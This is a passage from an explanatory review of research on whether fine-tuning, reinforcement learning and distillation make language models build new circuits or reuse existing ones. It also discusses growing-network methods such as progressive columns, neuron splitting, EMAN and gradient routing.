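- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT):** the model learns to reproduce a fixed set of worked solutions. Park and colleagues used this to approximate distillation in a model they could follow through training.
- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO):** the model writes several solutions to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL), where the model learns from a score instead of an example.

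After distillation, the circuit kept about two-thirds of the base model's heads and all of its MLPs, and gained a substantial number of other heads. During SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, about half of the emergent heads had appeared by step 100, mostly in the middle and later layers, and most stayed until the end. With GRPO, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit. The number of new heads rose and fell with the reward, and only a few remained at the end.

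Park and colleagues conclude that distillation and SFT add new components alongside old ones, while GRPO mainly makes better use of what the model already has. But a head that is new to a circuit may already have been active before training. A circuit contains only the highest-scoring connections, so a small change in importance can bring in a head that was just below the cut-off.

Some of the emergent heads probably had a role before training. The researchers took the heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and halved the output of the same heads in the base model. The base model's accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, but rose from 56% to 63% on an easier set called MATH. Neither score would have changed if the heads had been idle. The fall on AIME is only three problems out of 30, so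 the result isn't conclusive, but it suggests that these heads were existing parts that became more important, not a fresh module.

The choice of prompts could also make heads look new. To find the base model's circuit, Park and colleagues used that model's typical opening as the normal text and the reasoning model's opening as the altered text. For the reasoning model, they did the reverse. The two openings differ in style as well as in method. A reasoning model might begin, for example, "Okay, so I have this problem". Some emergent heads may therefore affect how an answer starts more than how the model solves the problem.

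Removing emergent heads had mixed effects. In a distilled model with 1.5 billion weights, removing between five and ten lowered all four benchmark scores, including a fall from 26.6% to 16.6% on the 2025 AIME. In a distilled model with 7 billion weights, removing them raised three of the four scores, including a rise from 40.0% to 53.3% on the 2024 AIME. The second result conflicts with the paper's claim that removing the heads consistently harmed performance, although the rise on the 2024 AIME could be chance because the test has only 30 problems.

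Removing about ten of the SFT heads had a much larger effect, often reducing scores to nearly zero, which is stronger evidence that the model had come to depend on them. However, the researchers removed heads by setting their outputs to zero, and Hanna and colleagues warn that this can harm a model simply because its later layers don't normally receive zeros. Removing a set of heads found with trivia questions also reduced all of the smaller distilled model's scores to zero. A collapse like this shows that a model needs the heads, but it doesn't show that they contain a new skill.

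A head that emerges during training may not improve the model. After SFT, the model started failing more problems than it started solving, so this experiment is stronger evidence that new components formed than that the model successfully learned a new skill.

In Llama-3.2-1B, which was weaker at mathematics to begin with, the emergent heads were instead spread over the early and middle layers, and GRPO recruited many more of them than it had in Qwen. Park and colleagues suggest that training had less to refine in Llama and so had to improve its skills more broadly. They compared only two models, which also differ in other ways. But if they are right, a network can also recruit new parts because its old ones aren't good enough at the task to be worth reusing.

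They also examined Qwen3-8B, a model that can either answer directly or reason at length first. The two modes' circuits overlapped heavily, and the reasoning mode had no heads of its own. The direct mode used many additional heads, and removing some of them raised scores on four of five benchmarks. The extra heads still seemed useful when the model could make many attempts at a problem, perhaps because they led to more varied solutions.

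### Learning when to use an old skill

A model could become much better at reasoning without learning any new kind of step. It might already be able to check a result or backtrack from a mistake, but rarely do so at the right moment.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this by trying to turn a base model into a reasoning model without changing its weights. Their method has four main steps:

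1. Take sentences from a reasoning model's solutions and sort them by the model's activity into between 5 and 15 categories, each a kind of reasoning step.
2. For each category, train a vector that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its activity, about 37% of the way through its layers.
3. Let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model reads along. Wherever the two agree on the next token, leave the base model alone.
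4. Wherever they disagree, use the reasoning model's activity to choose a category, and add that category's vector to the base model's activity.

The result is a hybrid in which the base model does the writing and the reasoning model influences when each kind of step occurs. The share of the improvement that the hybrid recovers is

(hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base),

where each term is an accuracy. On GSM8K, for example, a base model with 32 billion weights scored 69.5%, the hybrid scored 95.5%, and the version trained with RL scored 97.2%. The hybrid therefore recovered about 94% of the gain.

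Over three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gain for four models trained with RL, but only 11% for four distilled models. In the RL pairs, the hybrids steered 5% to 12% of the tokens. The results depended on the choice of vector. Picking categories at random reduced recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in the two pairs tested, and random vectors made the base model perform worse than using none.

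Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation also teaches it new ones. RL would then add something that controls existing modules, like building a small part on top of an intact adder. This part would resemble the gates that Csordás and colleagues' networks lacked.

The hybrid shows that the base model's own abilities are enough to produce most of the gain, but the RL model may not use those abilities unchanged. Training could have rebuilt them in other heads or neurons with much the same effect. Comparing the hybrid's circuits with the RL model's would help to rule this out.

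The reasoning model may also contribute more than timing. It identifies every position where it would have written something different, which could signal mistakes to the base model. Its predictions also helped train the small network that sets how strongly to steer. Venhoff and colleagues argue that such sparse steering can't supply the answers, and the poor results with random vectors support this. Still, choosing among 15 categories at 40 positions can convey about 156 bits, far more than a numerical answer requires, so sparsity alone doesn't rule out that the steering supplies answers.

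The average also combines different results for small and large gains. RL raised the smallest model's accuracy on MATH500 by 9 points, and the hybrid recovered 95% of that. It raised the largest model's accuracy by about 35 points, and the hybrid recovered 60%, which leaves 14 points unexplained. For the distilled models, the researchers acknowledge that low recovery might reflect a weakness in their vectors rather than new mechanisms.

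A different kind of experiment supports the idea that reasoning relies mostly on parts the model already had. Venhoff and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ward and colleagues that rank-1 adapters can recover 73% to 90% of reasoning performance. Such an adapter can change each weight matrix's output in only one direction. That leaves little room for a new procedure, so most of the performance must come from the frozen weights.

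### Narrow training can cause general changes

Fine-tuning usually covers a narrow set of problems, but it can change a model's behavior well beyond them. A worked example shows why a general change may be easier to learn than one that applies only where it is needed.

Suppose fine-tuning on arithmetic has to raise one of a model's outputs by 1. Training could increase the output's offset, which would raise it on every prompt. Or it could use a unit whose activation is *a* on arithmetic prompts and zero on all others. If the unit's outgoing weight is *b*, it raises the output by *ab* on arithmetic prompts.

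The offset has to grow to 1, so its square is 1. The unit needs ab = 1, so a² + b² is at least 2. A penalty on squared weights would therefore favour the general change. The general change is also faster at first, because gradient descent changes the offset at a rate equal to the error. If a and b both start at 0.1, the unit's contribution grows as slowly as the fresh path in the two-path illustration.

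If the training data contains only arithmetic, no example corrects the offset's effect on other prompts. If it also contains prompts whose outputs should stay the same, training on them pushes the offset back towards zero, and the unit produces the new behaviour instead. The old examples had the same effect in the two-path illustration. So training on a narrow dataset doesn't guarantee that a model learns a narrow change, and examples from outside the dataset may be what separates the new behaviour from the old.

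The reasoning experiments show some signs of this spread. After supervised fine-tuning on long solutions, Park and colleagues' model often replaced a few lines of algebra with lengthy substitutions, and then failed problems it had previously solved. It seems to have learned to write long solutions in general without learning which problems need them.

General changes can also help. Training the same base model with GRPO on grade-school problems raised its accuracy from 13.3% to about 20% on AIME and from 56% to about 67% on MATH over the first 100 to 200 steps. The model later lost part of these gains, possibly because it had begun to reuse solution patterns too specific to the training problems.

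Venhoff and colleagues' hybrids show that timing can matter a lot. When the researchers applied the vectors at random positions, the larger of the two hybrids they tested still recovered 28% of the gain, but the smaller one did worse than its base model. A change that ignores context may therefore produce part of a skill in one model but harm another.

None of these experiments compared a general solution with a narrow one that performed equally well on the training problems. They show that changes spread, but can't show whether this happens because the general solution needs smaller weights, is learned faster or has some other advantage.

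### Does capacity or complexity explain any of this?

None of these studies deliberately varied how full or complicated an existing module was, but Han and colleagues tested models of different sizes, including two from each of two families. The ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them rose from 3.5 to 4.3 between the Mistral models with 24 and 123 billion weights, but fell from 4.8 to 4.1 between the Qwen models with 32 and 72 billion. Size therefore had no consistent effect. However, it is a poor measure of module capacity, because a larger model has more room in every part and may also have learned more.

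A comparison by Venhoff and colleagues is more useful because it holds the starting network fixed. Three of their reasoning models began as Qwen2.5-32B, and all three ended with accuracies above 95% on every set of problems:

| Training | Average share of the gain that the hybrid recovered |
|---|---|
| RL | 68% |
| Distillation | 20% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 20% |

All three models began with the same capacity and the same existing functions. If the recovery scores measure how much each model relies on old mechanisms, differences in initial capacity or complexity can't explain why the scores vary. The models' training did differ. RL rewards any route to the right answer, so a model can succeed with steps it can already perform, whereas a distilled model has to imitate its teacher's steps even if its own would have worked.

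Capacity could still have played a part. Imitating a teacher in detail may demand more of a model than finding right answers in its own way, and a more demanding skill would fill an existing module sooner. Recovery was also close to zero for the two smallest distilled models and nearly 20% for the two largest. Venhoff and colleagues suggest that larger base models can already perform more of the teacher's steps, in which case the difference would come from earlier learning rather than spare capacity. The base models also came from different families, so size may not be the only cause.

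Park and colleagues' design could include the earlier freezing test for whether a module is full. After SFT recruits new heads, the experimenter would return to the base model, freeze every head outside its original circuit, and repeat the training to see whether the heads in that circuit can learn the skill alone.

The models from the work on sharpness-aware pretraining would be a good starting point to test the complexity claim, because they had similar pretraining losses but forgot different amounts. An experimenter could teach them the same new skill, keep old examples in the training data, and see whether the models that forgot more also start using more previously idle heads.

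## How do growing networks decide between extending a module and adding one?

Ordinary gradient descent has no step that compares changing an old module with starting a new one. Some systems do make that comparison, because their designers let the network grow during training and had to specify when it should. Their rules show what a useful criterion has to measure and where it fails, but they don't show what an ordinary network does.

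### A new column for every task

The simplest rule is always to add. Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, train one network, which they call a column, on the first task and then freeze it. For each later task they add a column with random starting weights, which also receives the activity of every earlier column. Layer i of column k computes

h_i^(k) = f(W_i^(k) h_{i−1}^(k) + Σ_{j<k} U_i^(k:j) h_{i−1}^(j)),

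where W holds the weights inside the new column, U holds the weights that bring in signals from older ones, and f is the activation curve. Training changes only the new column and its incoming connections, so the network can't forget. It can reuse an old module unchanged or ignore it, but it can't extend it.

The number of units grows in proportion to the number of tasks, but the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks, because each column connects to every earlier column. Between two hidden layers, ten columns of equal width have ten sets of internal weights and 45 sets of connections from older columns, for a total of 55 times as many weights as a single column.

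Rusu and colleagues tested the design on computer games, including versions of Pong with a flipped, zoomed or noisy picture. They scored each network by its average reward over training, as a percentage of the score of a single column trained from scratch. On the Pong variants, two columns scored 209% on average and ordinary fine-tuning scored 181%. Two columns still scored 134% when the first had random, frozen weights, so part of the gain came from the larger design rather than from what the first column had learned.

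They also measured how sensitive the network's choices were to small changes in each column's activity. A network that went from Pong to a mirror-image Pong reused the old column's early visual layers but had to relearn most of the next layer, because the ball and paddle were in new places. Going from Pong to noisy Pong required some new early filters, whereas going from noisy Pong to ordinary Pong required no new visual features. In every case the new column was available and the old one was safe from damage, but the old features varied in how useful they were for the new images.

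Across 72 three-column networks trained on Atari games, transfer was best when the last column reused old visual features and added some of its own, and worst when it relied entirely on old features. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the old features may have led quickly to a mediocre solution, or been good enough that the network stopped exploring better ways to play.

As the number of columns rose from two to four, the networks used a smaller share of the old features, and the newest column's features mattered less. Always adding a column therefore creates more capacity than the tasks use, which is a reason to look for evidence that a new column is needed before adding it.

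### When two copies help and one doesn't

*Splitting Steepest Descent for Growing Neural Architectures* (Liu, Wu and Wang, 2019) trains a network until changing its weights no longer reduces the loss, then tests whether replacing a neuron with two slightly different copies would reduce it.

A neuron with one adjustable number shows how this can happen. Suppose it outputs (x + θ)², where the input x is either 1 or −1, and the right answer is always 2. At θ = 0 it outputs 1 for both inputs. Changing θ slightly in either direction moves one output closer to 2 and the other further away. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss is ½(1 + θ²)², so θ = 0 is the best a single neuron can do.

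Now use two copies, one at θ and one at −θ, and average their outputs. The average is

½[(x + θ)² + (x − θ)²] = 1 + θ²

for both inputs. At θ = 1 it equals 2, and the loss is zero. Moving the copies in opposite directions cancels the changes that harmed the single neuron and leaves the part that helps.

The general test works the same way. If σ(θ, x) is a neuron's output and the two copies have weights θ + εv and θ − εv, the split changes the loss by about (ε²/2) vᵀSv, where

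S(θ) = E[Φ′(σ(θ, x)) ∇²σ(θ, x)].

Here Φ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the neuron's output, ∇²σ is the curvature of that output with respect to the neuron's weights, and E is the average over the training examples. Liu and colleagues call S the splitting matrix. Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is the lowest value vᵀSv can take for a direction v of length 1, so the best small split changes the loss by ε²λ_min/2. If λ_min is negative, splitting the neuron into two copies can reduce the loss. For small steps, more than two copies do no better.

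Moving a single neuron changes its output immediately, so the curvature of the loss has an extra term and becomes S + T, where T = E[Φ″ ∇σ ∇σᵀ] and Φ″ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the neuron's output. For losses such as squared error, T can't be negative. In the example, S is −2 and T is 4. The sum is positive, so a single neuron is stuck, but two copies can still reduce the loss because S alone is negative. If λ_min is positive, every small split increases the loss. *Steepest Descent Neural Architecture Optimization* (2020), a follow-up, describes gradient descent pushing the copies back to the original neuron.

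Liu and colleagues split the neurons whose matrices have the most negative eigenvalues, then resume ordinary training. They can calculate each neuron's matrix separately, so they can compare neurons in different layers and grow the network where a split would help most.

This is close to a mathematical version of the capacity claim. If the network already gives the right answers, Φ′ is zero, so S is zero and there is no reason to split. Growth requires an error that the existing neurons can't reduce through small changes. But the test can't detect a solution that needs a large change. Splitting doesn't produce a fresh module in the strict sense, because both copies begin with almost the same function as the old neuron.

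### Measuring what the current weights can't do

Waiting for training to stall can waste time if the network was too small from the start. Mitchell, Menzenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Expanding Neural Networks*, instead ask throughout training how much of the needed improvement the current weights can produce. Their natural expansion score is

η = gᵀF⁻¹g,

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and F, the Fisher matrix, describes how strongly changes in the weights affect the outputs. The score has a simple geometric meaning. List the change in each output that would reduce the loss fastest, keep only the part of this list that small changes to the weights can produce, square its length and divide by the number of examples.

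For example, suppose training contains one sum, which the network already gets right, and one product, for which its output is 1 too low. The ideal list of changes is (0, 1). If the adder's weights can only change both outputs by the same amount, the closest they can get is (½, ½), which has a squared length of ½, so the score is 0.25. A new unit that can change the product alone would raise the score to 0.5. A new unit that changes both outputs equally would add nothing, however strong its effect, because the adder can already do that.

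Mitchell and colleagues add capacity only if doing so would raise the score by more than a set percentage and by more than a fixed minimum. The percentage requirement limits how many units the network can add at once, because each addition must multiply the score by at least that factor, and the score can't exceed the value it would have if every ideal change were possible. The fixed minimum prevents growth when there is almost nothing left to improve. New units start with outgoing weights of zero, as reset units do in continual backpropagation, so adding them doesn't change the network's answers. The method can also insert whole layers.

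As in the two-path illustration, the outcome depends on whether old examples stay in training. The adder triggers growth while the sum is still in training. Otherwise, raising both outputs together would correct the product, and the rule would leave the network unchanged. The rule can therefore respond to interference between skills as well as to a lack of units.

However, the score reflects only small changes from the current weights. An adder that can't change products separately now might be able to after a long reorganisation. Like the splitting test, the score could therefore lead to growth even when the freezing test would show that the old units had enough capacity.

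### One path that becomes two

*EMAN* applies a stricter rule to a network that learns several tasks through one shared path. Before adding a second path, the system tests what would happen if it had two copies of the existing one and moved them apart. It first uses the path's output twice, as p₁ and p₂, as if it came from two identical copies. These copies are virtual, so the network still stores and runs only one path.

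There is an obstacle to testing identical copies. Moving the first copy forward and the second back has the same effect as doing the reverse, so the loss has no slope in that direction. EMAN therefore includes an adjustable number φ, called the relative phase, and adds the term

κ sin(φ)(p₁ − p₂)

to the signal that reaches the output layers, where κ is a constant. The term is zero while the copies are identical. But if φ isn't zero, separating them even slightly changes the signal, and the loss can then have a slope that shows which way to move them.

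The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Train the single path, and check at intervals whether a nonzero φ would reduce the loss. If the evidence persists, let training adjust φ.
2. Find the direction d in which separating the copies would reduce the loss fastest. Calculate it on different subsets of the training data and check that the answers agree.
3. Move the virtual copies a small distance s in opposite directions and measure the difference in loss, D = L(ω + sd, ω − sd) − L(ω, ω), where ω is the path's weights. D must be negative.
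4. Require every test to pass at several consecutive checks (two in the main settings), along with checks for numerical stability.
5. Create two real paths with weights ω + εd and ω − εd, where ε is small, and train them independently.

Steps 2 and 4 guard against different mistakes. A direction that helps only some of the examples may reflect chance, and one that helps only briefly may reflect a passing stage of training. EMAN can't undo a split, so a mistaken one would permanently increase the computation needed to run the network.

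The clearest test used a path with a known capacity. Three tasks depended on six hidden factors, and the path had a rank of 3. The experimenters varied the rank that the tasks needed together. The scores are R², the share of the variation in the answers that the network explained:

| Rank the tasks needed | One shared path | EMAN | Did EMAN split? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | No, in all three runs |
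| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | No |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.87 | Yes, in all three runs |

When the tasks needed a rank of 6, a version that could adjust φ but never split also scored 0.48, so the improvement came from the second path, not from the extra term. This is good evidence that the rule can detect a severe shortage of capacity and avoid splitting a path that already has enough.

The middle row shows a failure that *EMAN* describes as a false negative. The path needed one more direction, but the evidence didn't persist long enough to trigger a split. A decision not to grow is therefore weak evidence that a module has enough room, especially if the rule is strict.

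In one of the runs that split, neither path contained all six factors, but the two together contained them almost perfectly, so the paths had learned different things. But the analysis assigned all three tasks mainly to the same path, so the split gave the network more capacity without creating a module for any particular task.

### Growing when new tasks arrive

The image experiments tested whether EMAN could grow at the right time. The networks learned to label the contents of photographs and estimate properties such as the direction each surface faced. Some tasks were included from the start, and others were added at epoch 21 of 40, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. EMAN split at epoch 21 in all three runs on each of two datasets.

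EMAN ran one path for the first 20 of its 40 training epochs and two for the rest, so training the paths took 75% as much computation as in a network with two paths throughout. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes, EMAN's results were on average 2.3% better than those of a single shared path, compared with 1.1% for the network that always had two. On PASCAL-Context, the gains were 0.4% and 0.3%. These differences are small, and the results varied between runs.

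A network that split on a fixed schedule at epoch 21 saved the same amount of computation as EMAN and gained 2.0% on NYUv2. Most of the benefit therefore came from delaying the second path. EMAN's advantage is that users don't have to specify in advance when the new tasks will arrive.

EMAN also split oddly early. In the only run where the new tasks all arrived at epoch 11, it split in that same epoch, although a rule that requires evidence at two consecutive checks should lag behind the change unless some of the evidence had built up earlier. When the tasks arrived gradually between epochs 11 and 15, EMAN again split at epoch 11 and ended up 0.4% worse than the shared path. A comparison network that never split did 0.7% better than the shared path. So a rule based on persistent evidence can still add a path that doesn't help.

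The testing can also slow training. In another NYUv2 experiment, with a path one-eighth as wide, EMAN split in two of three runs and used about 70% as much computation to train its paths as the network with two paths. But the repeated checks made training take 2.24 times as long. After a split, both paths also have to run whenever someone uses the network.

### Adding a module for unfamiliar inputs

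The rules so far depend on the loss, but *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) uses a criterion based on activity inside the network. Each layer contains several modules, and each module has an attached part that reconstructs the module's input from its output. A large reconstruction error suggests that the input is unlike those the module was trained on. The layer's output is an average of its modules' outputs, weighted towards the modules with lower reconstruction error.

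The system tracks the mean and standard deviation of each module's familiarity score. If a module's reconstruction error averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.02, an error of 0.18 on a new batch is four standard deviations above the mean. The system adds a new module when this deviation exceeds a chosen threshold for every module in the layer. It freezes the old modules when a task ends, so it can reuse them but not extend them.

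A new module near the input first goes through what Ostapenko and colleagues call a projection phase, in which training adjusts its output to resemble the data that modules in later layers have already processed. This addresses the routing problem that Csordás and colleagues suspected in the scrambled-digit experiment, because the loss directly rewards output that old modules can use.

In one test, the last of six image tasks repeated the first with less training data. The system reached 67.2% accuracy with about 16 modules, without being given the task each image came from at test time. Separate networks for each task reached 62.7% with 24 modules. On longer sequences of 30 and 100 tasks, the system created far fewer modules than a comparison method that was given the task identities, but was less accurate overall.

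Unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign that a network needs a new function. In another sequence, the last task differed from the first in its labels. Ostapenko and colleagues' system reached 66.7% when it was given the task for each test image, but only 55.1% when it had to infer the task from the image. Addition and multiplication pose the same problem, because both can take 2 and 6 as inputs and only the operation marker differs. Almost all of the input might therefore be familiar to a module that can't compute the answer. Input can also be unfamiliar when no new function is needed. If numbers appear in a new typeface, for example, the old adder may need only a new way to read them.

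*EMAN* describes two systems from 2026 that apply rules of this kind to mixtures of experts. MASS, by Park and Park, adds experts when it detects a drift in the meaning of the data its existing experts receive. As a language model learns successive sets of instructions, GoD-MoE, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates how many experts the new material needs and adds them as low-rank adapters. These adapters leave the original weights in place, so they resemble small progressive columns more than split neurons. Both systems begin with separate experts or a declared sequence of tasks, whereas EMAN begins with a single path.

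### Choosing where learning goes

An engineer can also control where a skill forms without adding anything when the skill arrives. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues choose a region of the network in advance and direct the training signal from certain examples to it. The network computes its answers normally. But as training works backwards from the loss, it multiplies the signal along each connection by a number α that depends on the example:

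∂̃L/∂v = Σ_u α_vu (∂̃L/∂u)(∂u/∂v),

where v is a part of the network, the u are the parts that receive its output, and the tildes mark the modified slopes. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary training, and setting one to 0 blocks learning through that connection.

Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and directed learning from the word "California" to a single dimension of its activity in 13 of its 20 layers. Other words, including "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became closely associated with that dimension, although the researchers had not directed them there.

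They call this absorption, meaning that a chosen region also takes over related learning from examples that nobody directed to it. A second experiment tested this by removing the region. The researchers trained a small language model on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland. They added neurons to the model and labelled some of these forest stories, so that learning from selected words in them went to the added neurons. The unlabelled forest stories trained the model as usual. After training, the researchers deleted the added neurons and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the general damage.

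Deleting the neurons made the model worse at forest stories in general. Whenever some of the stories were unlabelled, deletion left the model with less of the skill than a new model trained without the labelled stories. The new model can still learn about forests from the unlabelled stories, whereas in the original model, absorption can draw that learning into the region that the researchers later delete.

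Cloud and colleagues explain absorption in three steps. Training on labelled examples first creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features then reduce the error on related, unlabelled examples. As a result, little error remains to train the same features elsewhere in the network.

The chosen region may also do most of the remaining learning, because labelled examples have already strengthened its weights and strong paths learn faster. But this absorption works only if the region is active on the unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which has a separate expert for each kind of text and activates only one expert per layer at a time. Unlabelled forest stories went to the general expert, so that expert also learned about forests. Deleting the forest expert then removed the skill only if every forest story had a label.

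### How strong is the evidence for absorption?

In a third experiment, researchers trained a model with 700 million weights and directed what it learned from 20 virology-related words to a small region. They deleted the region, repaired the model with general text, and then retrained it on two examples of the material they wanted it to forget. Its loss was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion on that material and 0.032 higher on general text. When they left the 20 words out of the calculation, the increase on the material to be forgotten was still 0.171, so the region had affected more than those words.

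But before the repair, deleting the region increased the loss on general text more than on virology text (by 1.94 compared with 1.69). The model therefore also used the region for general text. By the standard of a double dissociation, the region was a poor module until further training compensated for the general damage.

In the forest experiment, the method could give the ordinary neurons a negative learning rate for the selected words, which pushes them away from predicting those words. This could make the remaining model worse at unlabelled stories even without absorption. This is less of a concern in the California experiment, which only blocked learning outside the chosen dimension. However, that experiment measured associations between words and didn't test what the model lost when that dimension was removed.

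Absorption also appeared in a simple game where an agent moved around a grid towards a diamond or a ghost. One expert learned from games labelled as ending at the diamond, another learned from those labelled as ending at the ghost, and both could learn from unlabelled games. With labels for only 5% of outcomes, using the diamond expert alone worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. The researchers also trained the gate that chose between the experts, so part of this success may be due to the gate.

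A more direct test would train two copies of the same network with the same labelled examples. On unlabelled examples, one copy would keep the chosen region active and the other would switch it off. If absorption is the cause, the second copy should learn the related features elsewhere, and deleting the region should harm that copy less.

Absorption implies that a network is unlikely to build a second copy of a feature if the first already reduces the error on new examples. The networks that learned addition twice don't contradict this, because their first adder never received the second pair of numbers and so couldn't reduce the error on that sum. Cloud and colleagues' explanation also predicts that when a network that can add learns to multiply, the parts of the adder that already help with products, such as those that read digits, should take on more of the new learning. The error they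 can't reduce would be left to train other units.
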